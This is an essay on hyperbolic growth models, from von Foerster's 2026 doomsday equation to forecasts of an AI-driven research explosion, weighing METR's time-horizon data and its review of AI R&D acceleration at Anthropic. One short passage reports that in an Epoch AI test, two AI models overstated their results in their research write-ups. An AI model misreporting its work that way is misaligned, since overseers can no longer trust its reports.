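Biologists often assume that an animal population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because the animals compete for food. The resulting curve levels off and fits fruit flies in a milk bottle reasonably well. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested that people are different because they can communicate. A larger human population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

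To test this idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is very nearly a hyperbola. The growth rate at any date is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling uses up about half of the remaining time. The typical estimate was about 7% away from the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the final date to within 300 years from the population figures of his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

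The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explains that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with later estimates. Kremer (1993) compiled the estimates up to 1980 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the last row uses a United Nations projection from INED's *All countries*.

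| Year | Population, formula | Population, estimate | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% | 0.8% |

Population growth fell below the formula's predicted rate during the 1970s. The total population took much longer to fall behind, because in the 1960s it had grown faster than predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Someone tracking growth rates could therefore have noticed the break about twenty years before someone tracking only the totals.

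The break came from falling birth rates. Women had an average of about 5.3 births in 1963 and 2.2 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. For most of history, extra resources had allowed more children to survive, but richer families began to choose to have fewer. Money doesn't easily reverse that choice. Fertility in prosperous Singapore fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, and the government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026.

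World population is still growing, and the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Population Education's *2024 UN World Population Prospects* (2025). But the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, for the first time, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). After separating each country's own fertility trend from the worldwide one, they found that 219 of the 236 national trends pointed downwards and none was levelling off.

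The equation would have failed even if families had kept wanting as many children as they could feed. Growth of 114% a year requires more than two births a year for every woman and girl alive. Alexander (2019) points out in *1960* that even with unlimited resources, people can only reproduce so fast. The population loop had a minimum generation time, and Ord's theorem rules out a singularity in any process that has one.

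Von Foerster probably knew all this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says it was tongue-in-cheek. By Rocha's account, von Foerster meant it to show that a model with unchanging rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to encourage people to limit population growth. Von Foerster's paper proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, perhaps by taxing families with more than two children. Births per woman have since fallen by more than half.

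### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues only sketched why a larger population should grow faster, and Kremer supplied a mechanism. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to a subsistence level.

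Let A be the level of technology, N the population and s the share of output that goes to landowners. Because the amount of land is fixed, income per person is proportional to A/N^s, so it rises with technology and falls as the population grows. If income always returns to subsistence, N must be proportional to A^(1/s). Kremer considered one-third a generous value for s. At that value, doubling A at first doubles income per person, and the population then grows eightfold before income returns to subsistence.

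Technology improves at a proportional rate of gN, where g is the research productivity of one person. Population therefore grows at a proportional rate of gN/s, which gives

dN/dt = (g/s)N².

This is the feedback equation with a growth exponent of 2. Growth remains explosive even with fairly steep diminishing returns to ideas. If β measures those returns, as in Jones's equation, the exponent is 2 − sβ. When β is 1, a fixed number of people add a fixed amount to technology each year, and the exponent is still about 1.67.

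Kremer's data begin a million years ago, with a population of 125,000 growing by about 0.0003% a year. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, roughly in proportion, as his model predicts.

A rising trend over time could have many causes, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of the Old World, the Americas and Australia after rising seas separated them. Those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in technology and population. There are only a handful of such cases, but they are better evidence for his mechanism than another good fit to total world population.

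They are especially useful because other mechanisms can produce the same curve. In a model by the economist Ronald Lee, crowding forces people to adopt new technology. Kremer objected that, if so, rising incomes should have reduced the effort people put into inventing, but income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history.

His simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately. In a fuller version, population can grow only so fast, so income gradually rises above subsistence. If people with high incomes have fewer children, the rise in income eventually reduces population growth and breaks the loop.

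### Roodman and the year 2047

Once people stop turning extra income into extra children, economic output may be a better measure of growth than population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model with random shocks to many millennia of gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The model gives a probability for each future path instead of a single date.

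Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) found that an explosion from the 2019 level of output was "essentially inevitable", with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, written by a colleague, adds that the model gives a 50% probability of annual growth reaching 30%, roughly ten times the recent rate, by 2043.

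Roodman called this inevitability implausible, though he didn't think it invalidated the approach. His model has only one variable, and he suggested that a model with several might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. When he added natural resources to the model and let the economy affect them, the infinities disappeared, and an explosion could lead to a collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that a wide range of futures is credible. This is much weaker support for an explosion than the date of 2047 suggests.

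The historical data are also less reliable than the smooth curves suggest, because nobody measured world output in 1000 BC. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run. One is DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998), which used Kremer's population figures and had to assume how income behaved before 1820, in one version by calculating it from population growth. The other is the Maddison Project, whose founder, Angus Maddison, relied heavily on the historians McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, as did Kremer.

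A curve fitted to early world output is therefore largely fitted to population, so neither the output curve nor the population curve is independent evidence for the other. The population estimates are uncertain too. Kremer's estimate for AD 1 is nearly 80% higher than the value from von Foerster's formula, although the formula very closely fitted the estimates available in 1960.

### Several curves through the same points

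Even with perfect data, a forecaster would have to choose which curve to fit. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust von Foerster's equation, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. That change moves the date by more than seventy years, thirteen times the published margin of error.

The data can still rule out some curves. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, analysed six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected exponential growth at a constant rate in all six cases. A hyperbola usually fitted better than the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. This is good evidence that progress in information technology sped up over those periods, but not that it was heading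 for a singularity.

Nagy and colleagues treat the date of a fitted singularity as the latest date by which the process must change into something else, not as a time when anything will become infinite. Population growth changed decades before its fitted date. On this reading, a hyperbola is evidence that a trend will break, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether the break will be an intelligence explosion or a slowdown.

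### Milestones on a chart

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a set of charts of major events, from the formation of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The charts plot each event by how long ago it happened and how long it was until the next one. The intervals get shorter toward the present.

Kurzweil called this pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed one of the charts and showed that it is hyperbolic. If the interval between events is turned into a number of events per year, the rate is almost exactly

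2.054 / (2029 − t).

This gives about one major shift per millennium around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. The fit is nearly perfect across billions of years, which should raise suspicion. Any list in which each event falls halfway between the previous event and the end date gives a rate of 2 divided by the years remaining. Somebody who picked events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years before 2029 would produce the same curve, whatever the events were.

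People who compile such lists could easily do something similar without noticing. They know the recent past in much greater detail, so the printing press and the computer each get an entry while a hundred thousand years of stone tools may share one. The dates in the chart came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had combined lists from various scientific sources. He assumed the milestones were equally important, which nobody can check by measurement. Modis thought an S-shaped curve was a more realistic continuation than an exponential, so he forecast a slowdown from the same dates.

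Korotayev also analysed a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled from entirely different sources, and found that a very similar curve fits it, with a singularity in 2027. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of Modis's sources. But both lists are modern, and their compilers may both have divided recent history more finely than earlier history. A list from 1700 that pointed to 2030 would be far more persuasive, because its compiler would have had the same detailed view of the seventeenth century that we have of the twentieth.

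Korotayev believes the pattern is real but sees no reason to expect technological progress to speed up by orders of magnitude near 2029. He interprets the date as an inflection point, after which change begins to slow.

### When one technology runs out

Individual technologies typically follow an S-curve, with slow early progress, then rapid improvement, then a plateau. Thorstad warns that anyone who extends the rapid part is likely to miss the plateau, and he cites the population forecast as an example. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Thorstad points out that this sharp acceleration will end with a relatively modest effect on the total. Since a fast start doesn't establish that growth will stay fast, advocates of the singularity have to show that it will do so through many orders of magnitude.

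Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Suppose each technology levels off at ten times the performance of its predecessor. If a new one arrives every ten years, performance grows exponentially on average, although each technology follows an S-curve. The overall trend is super-exponential if new technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals, and it ends if the next one never arrives.

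So S-curves in particular technologies are compatible with any of the three outcomes, and a forecaster needs some reason to expect a successor on time. For computing hardware, the reason is a fairly short list of past successions. In a feedback model, AI researchers invent the successor, so the forecast depends on how good they are at inventing it, which the old S-curves don't show.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

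Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead fits world output with three phases of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with output growing roughly a hundred times as fast in each phase as in the one before. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) described the acceleration as "lumpy", with most of it concentrated in the transitions between phases.

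Kremer's table supports this for farming. Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, the population less than doubled, but its growth rate rose 15-fold. Over the next four thousand years, the population rose from 7 million to 170 million. On the simple version of Kremer's model, the growth rate should also have risen 24-fold, but it fell slightly, from 0.07% to 0.06% a year. That looks much more like a jump followed by steady exponential growth than a hyperbola.

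The industrial period is harder to fit into Hanson's scheme. Between 1750 and 1960, population and its growth rate both rose a little over fourfold, as Kremer's model predicts. Alexander, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that the Industrial Revolution did not break the trend in total output. In his view, output had been growing faster and faster all along, until population could no longer keep up and the gains went into higher incomes instead of more people. Alexander admits that this depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. The ancient figures are also rough, so defenders of the smooth curve can attribute some of the flat stretch to bad estimates, as well as to wars and plagues.

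The choice affects how much warning people would get. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up gradually, whereas on Hanson's reading it can speed up suddenly after centuries in which the growth rate hardly changes. At 3% annual growth, world output doubles in a little over twenty years. If another phase were again a hundred times as fast, output would double in about three months. But this extrapolates from two transitions and doesn't identify what would cause a third.

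### Looking for a singularity in the national accounts

The economist William Nordhaus tried to avoid such long extrapolations by looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that if computers can replace other inputs easily enough, they should gradually come to dominate the economy as their price falls. Productivity growth should then accelerate, capital owners should receive a rising share of income, and information equipment should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Most of his tests for these signs failed, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

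If growth follows a simple hyperbola with an exponent of 2 and is now 3% a year, the singularity is about 33 years away, and growth will be over 4% in ten years. A decade of steady growth is therefore decent evidence that the economy is not on that curve.

Nordhaus's tests provide poor evidence about a loop of AI self-improvement that hasn't started. He ran them before AI systems were doing much research, and a company's software could improve very quickly for a while before the effect appeared in national income. The tests are best suited to detecting a broad economic acceleration already under way. They would need repeating as AI takes over more work, when the share of income going to capital may be more revealing than total output.

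### People produced the old record

Even if the critics are wrong and growth sped up smoothly for ten thousand years, that would not imply an intelligence explosion, because humans did the research and AI improving AI contributed nothing to the trend.

Moore's law can be explained without feedback, because companies kept increasing their research effort. World population is more relevant because it did grow through a feedback loop, in which ideas supported more people and more people had more ideas. If Kremer is right, growth accelerated in the past because progress increased the number of inventors. That would make the general mechanism more plausible and refute the claim that diminishing returns to ideas always prevent acceleration.

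But the feedback in Kremer's loop is stronger than in software. If land's share of output is one-third, doubling the level of technology eventually multiplies the number of inventors by eight, while doubling the efficiency of AI software on fixed hardware only doubles the number of AI researchers. Kremer's loop can therefore accelerate when the returns to research, r, are as low as one-third, whereas a software intelligence explosion needs an r above 1.

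The gap is wider in Kremer's version with capital and a land share of one-tenth, where the threshold for r is only 0.1. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of about 0.25 for the American economy would be enough to make population explode in that version, but it is a quarter of what a software explosion requires. So a researcher could accept the whole history of accelerating growth and consistently predict that a software loop would fizzle. Predicting an explosion requires measuring the returns in software, so the estimates of r matter more than the length of the historical curve.

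### Turning money back into researchers

There is a good argument that AI could nevertheless restore the feedback loop that once accelerated economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, starts from two facts that seem to conflict: world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years. The fall in birth rates can explain both. While higher output led to a larger population, labour, capital and technology all increased one another. After birth rates fell, output could still buy more machines, but it no longer led to more people.

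Alexander says industrial economies lacked a way to "convert money into researchers". In the past, more money meant more food, then more people, then more inventors. Industrial societies instead built tractors, which can do the work of many farm labourers but can't invent better tractors. If AI systems could do research, a richer economy could build more computers and run more AI researchers on them, and their discoveries would make it richer again. Alexander thinks this could restore hyperbolic growth, even if the AI were not much smarter than people, until some other bottleneck stopped it.

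This answers part of the objection by giving a reason to expect the old mechanism to work with a new kind of inventor. AI inventors would also be much quicker to produce, because a child takes decades to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of an AI as soon as it has a free computer.

The argument requires AI that can do nearly all of an inventor's work, because otherwise people will remain the scarce input. The feedback loop also depends on money and computers, so the historical comparison supports an explosion in which the stock of hardware grows, but gives much less support to a software intelligence explosion.

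Hanson has a different reason for doubting that AI would introduce something new: tools have always helped people make better tools. Smiths used hammers to make hammers, and engineers use computers to design chips. If such feedback has operated throughout history and usually led to fairly steady growth, the fact that AI can help improve AI doesn't by itself establish that growth will accelerate.

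The best reply to Hanson's comparison is that earlier tools made people more productive without replacing them. Even with excellent chip design software, each company still needed engineers, and the software couldn't supply more of them. A tool that does the whole job increases the number of researchers directly. This difference is large, but it emerges gradually as AI takes over more of the work. As long as people still do some of it, AI is partly another tool of the kind Hanson has in mind, so his comparison should be a better guide to the early stages of automation than to the end.

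### Straight lines drawn by sceptics

Sceptics also extrapolate, most often by assuming that the steady growth of the last century, perhaps 2% a year per person, will continue through the arrival of AI. This treats automated research as one more invention like electricity or the computer. It makes the same mistake as citing Moore's law as evidence for an explosion, because human researchers produced both trends.

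*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that the flat growth record since 1880 doesn't count against models with diminishing returns to ideas, such as Jones's, because these models give steady growth while the population grows exponentially. But the same models give super-exponential growth if higher output once again leads to more people, or to AI systems that can take their place.

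In Jones's equation, technology grows in the long run at r times the growth rate of the research workforce, where r measures the returns to research. If r is 0.25 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and it can do so for a century without accelerating. If AI then makes the effective number of researchers grow by 40% a year, technology eventually improves by about 10% a year. Extrapolating the old trend would underestimate this growth rate by a factor of ten, even though r hasn't changed and is far too low for a software intelligence explosion.

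Von Foerster's date, which sceptics cite, failed because families wanted fewer children, so a growing economy stopped producing more people. AI companies have no obvious equivalent of that preference, since extra revenue makes it easier to buy computers and competition gives them a reason to do so. A loss of investor interest or a shortage of electricity could still break the link between revenue and computing power. Sceptics have to argue for a particular obstacle of this kind, though believers also have to argue that returns will be sufficient.

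Even without AI, the straight line isn't a safe forecast. By the same equation, if the number of human researchers stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero. Research organisations can postpone this by hiring a larger share of the population, but that share can't exceed 100%. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick list slow growth among the main economic consequences of falling fertility, so a forecast of 2% growth a year indefinitely also depends on a new source of researchers.

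## Whether measures of current AI show the loop at work

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If this work speeds up AI progress, trend lines fitted to recent models should have become steeper. Some have, but a line's steepness depends partly on the unit on the vertical axis, and feedback is only one possible cause of an upward bend.

### One chess record on three scales

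Suppose a chess program gains 400 rating points every ten years and plays each new version against the original. The standard rating formula gives these results:

| Years | Rating gained | Points won for each point lost | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially and the expected share levels off, although all three columns describe the same games. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the odds as more fundamental. The statistical model behind the ratings gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's rating is the logarithm of their strength, adjusted to resemble an older chess ranking.

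Such ratings are part of Thorstad's evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. He concludes that intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew super-exponentially. For example, if every tenfold increase in computing power adds ten points of intelligence, going from 10 points to 20 takes ten times the computing power, going from 20 to 40 takes a further hundredfold increase, and going from 40 to 80 takes a further ten-thousandfold increase.

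Thorstad anticipates the objection that performance rose slowly because the problems kept getting harder, but he thinks the increasing difficulty would then be the obstacle. He also cites scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, training data and computing power. He says that under the leading versions of these laws, increasing these inputs doesn't produce even the proportional gains that Chalmers's argument needs.

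Ord, who doesn't mention Thorstad, thinks reports of linear progress in chess confuse people, because the same record could equally support a headline about exponential progress. This makes the chess and Go evidence much weaker. Thorstad's scientific examples need a separate answer, because progress in areas such as weather forecasting isn't measured in Elo ratings.

The choice of scale is less arbitrary for a feedback loop, because the relevant measure is the effect on research. If every 400 points of some rating made AI research twice as fast, linear growth in the rating would mean exponential growth in research speed. If every 400 points saved each researcher one more hour a week, the same linear growth would speed up research only slightly. The rating alone can't show which is true.

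### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The time horizon, the most widely used measure of general progress, has a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current suite, which has more than a hundred tasks. A three-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish the same task in minutes.

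The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every 140 days. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update of January 2026, METR (2026) fitted a line to many more models and found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days since 2023. The line got steeper, but how much depends on the tasks used to measure it. With the previous task suite, METR had put the recent doubling time at 165 days, with an error range of 129 to 211. With the new suite, the long-run figure barely changed, but the recent one fell by a fifth.

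The newest models are also close to the top of the scale, and METR acknowledged in the update that they failed relatively few of its tasks. The longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and METR warns against using the suite to estimate longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, but near the top of the scale a few successes or failures can change an estimate a lot. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

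### An infinite horizon without infinite intelligence

Longer tasks would raise this ceiling but wouldn't remove a deeper problem with the unit. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of ruining a task in each hour of work, and engineers reduce that chance by the same amount every year until it reaches zero in year ten. Its 50% horizon is 69 hours at the start, 139 hours after five years, 693 hours after nine and infinite in year ten. The horizon follows a hyperbola with a singularity even though the error rate falls at a constant pace.

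Ord compares an infinite time horizon to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in other coordinates. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's suite, however long they were. But it might still be unable to keep learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

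The horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle. It could grow without shortening the time needed to train a successor, so even an infinite horizon would not make the feedback loop infinitely fast.

### Straight lines and shrinking doublings

A simple extrapolation starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps the doubling time constant. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table applies that assumption to the newer data.

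| Assumption | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | early 2028 | early 2030 | never |
| Doubling every 131 days | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 | never |
| First doubling takes 131 days, each later one 10% less | spring 2027 | early 2028 | September 2029 |

The argument for shrinking doubling times is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Somebody who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one may require learning something new. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on task length, so its horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

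Critics objected that the forecast largely depends on the assumption that doubling times keep shrinking. The shrinking intervals always add up to ten times the first one, or about three and a half years. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same day whether it starts at 12 hours or 12 seconds, and better measurements of today's models would hardly affect the date. METR's two doubling times don't show whether the assumption is correct, because they fit both a gradual shortening and a single change of slope around 2023.

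The argument about skills also doesn't depend on feedback. If it is right, growth in the time horizon will accelerate even if people do all the research at a steady pace, so a steeper curve will be poor evidence that AI is improving AI.

The later AI Futures Model, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, represents the feedback explicitly. It uses time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding, then calculates how automated coding and better research judgement speed up further progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* classes the group's work with models based on Jones's equation and objects to how such models add up researchers. The models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, such a model may exaggerate what a large number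 of mediocre AI researchers can achieve.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from METR's review of Anthropic's records, which Anthropic invited. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

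The published case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

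Each additional point on this index represents the same percentage gain in efficiency, so a straight line is already exponential growth, and a steeper one means that the growth rate rose. METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. If a point on Anthropic's version corresponds to the 15% efficiency gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the public index, the old pace was equivalent to making algorithms about eight times as efficient each year, and the new pace to making them nearly sixty times as efficient.

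*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

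Chan and Huamani (2026) caution in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade, and that progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

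It is also disputed whether the record shows a jump, a steeper slope or both. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no change of slope, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. On that reading, a larger type of model caused part of the doubling, and only the rest is an acceleration that might continue.

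### Anthropic's threshold and the effort behind a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The July 2026 version, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), requires the company to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automated research as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

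Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers call it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early-warning threshold, but agree that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic's announcement shows that the company with the fullest access to the data takes a doubling seriously, but it adds little further evidence, because an expectation is enough to meet the threshold.

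If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Since faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

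Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Its agreement with the calculated figure is only weak support, because the calculation is very sensitive to the weight on labour. At a weight of one-third, which Ho and Whitfill used, the required speed-up is two to three cubed, or 8- to 27-fold. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a survey of the company's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

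Growth in code output is also hard to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer from it how much Anthropic's researchers had sped up, and notes that some colleagues disagree with the result. A commenter explained part of the reasoning. If researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that must keep pace with the code, even instant coding can only double the amount of code they use. A much larger increase means they have found ways to replace the other work with code, or much of the extra code is worth little. For instance, engineers might test far more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

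### What agents achieve on their own

Results are less dramatic when models are tested on complete research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

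*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports on "shadow evaluations", in which experimenters gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. They then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the questions.

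One training method and two papers are very small samples, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better researchers. The results are compatible with METR's, because an agent that can't choose promising ideas can still greatly speed up a person's research by writing the code and running the tests. If that is what's happening, each improvement still depends on people to choose the ideas, and the loop isn't closed.

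### More inputs, better tools or a self-sustaining loop

A company's trend line can steepen because the company adds computers, people or data, or because new AI tools give its researchers a one-off boost. In a self-sustaining loop, by contrast, AI progress raises its own growth rate, and would keep doing so even if the company stopped adding staff and computers.

| Explanation | What happens to the growth rate over time | If staff and computers stop growing | If researchers keep using today's AI |
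|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs | follows spending | progress slows | little changes |
| One-off boost from tools | jumps, then drifts back | progress slows | little changes |
| Self-sustaining feedback | keeps rising as AI improves | progress keeps accelerating | the acceleration fades |

Total inputs to AI can accelerate even if each company keeps growing at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. For example, if one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, initially a tenth its size, grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows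 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Revenue pays for computers, so this shift in shares could also make the industry's computing inputs grow faster.

METR's finding about training compute makes the first explanation less likely for Anthropic, but a full account would also have to subtract growth in staff and in computing power for experiments. In a July note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) pointed out that nobody can work out AI's share of an acceleration without estimating the other contributions. METR also warned that capability measures lag, because the gains show up only when the next model exists.

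The second explanation predicts that a one-time boost from AI speeds up progress only temporarily, which observers can check. If growth is steady in Jones's equation, the research workforce doubles every year and λ is 0.5, then tools that suddenly quadruple every researcher's output double the pace of progress. If the tools never improve again, the pace falls to about 1.5 times the old one after a year and 1.3 times after two, because each new idea takes more work. Holding the doubled pace would require the boost from AI to double every year as well.

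If Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace for several years without extra growth in staff or computers, a one-off boost becomes an implausible explanation. But a steady doubled pace isn't self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the growth rate to keep rising even after the growth of outside inputs is subtracted. A year of data is too short to show this, even though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation assumes feedback that the data have yet to establish.

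If AI tools cause the acceleration, it should follow their adoption after a delay, which dprkay expects to be fairly long because researchers first have to use a model and then train its successor. A jump that coincides with the release of a larger model suggests that the model's size was responsible. If the tools are the cause, a company with much better internal tools than its rivals should also pull further ahead of them, whereas cheaper chips would speed up every company.

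An experiment would be better still. A company could randomly assign some teams to use last year's AI and others to use the newest, give both groups the same computers, and compare how much they improve the same model. This would measure how much the newer AI helps without relying on staff surveys or counts of code.

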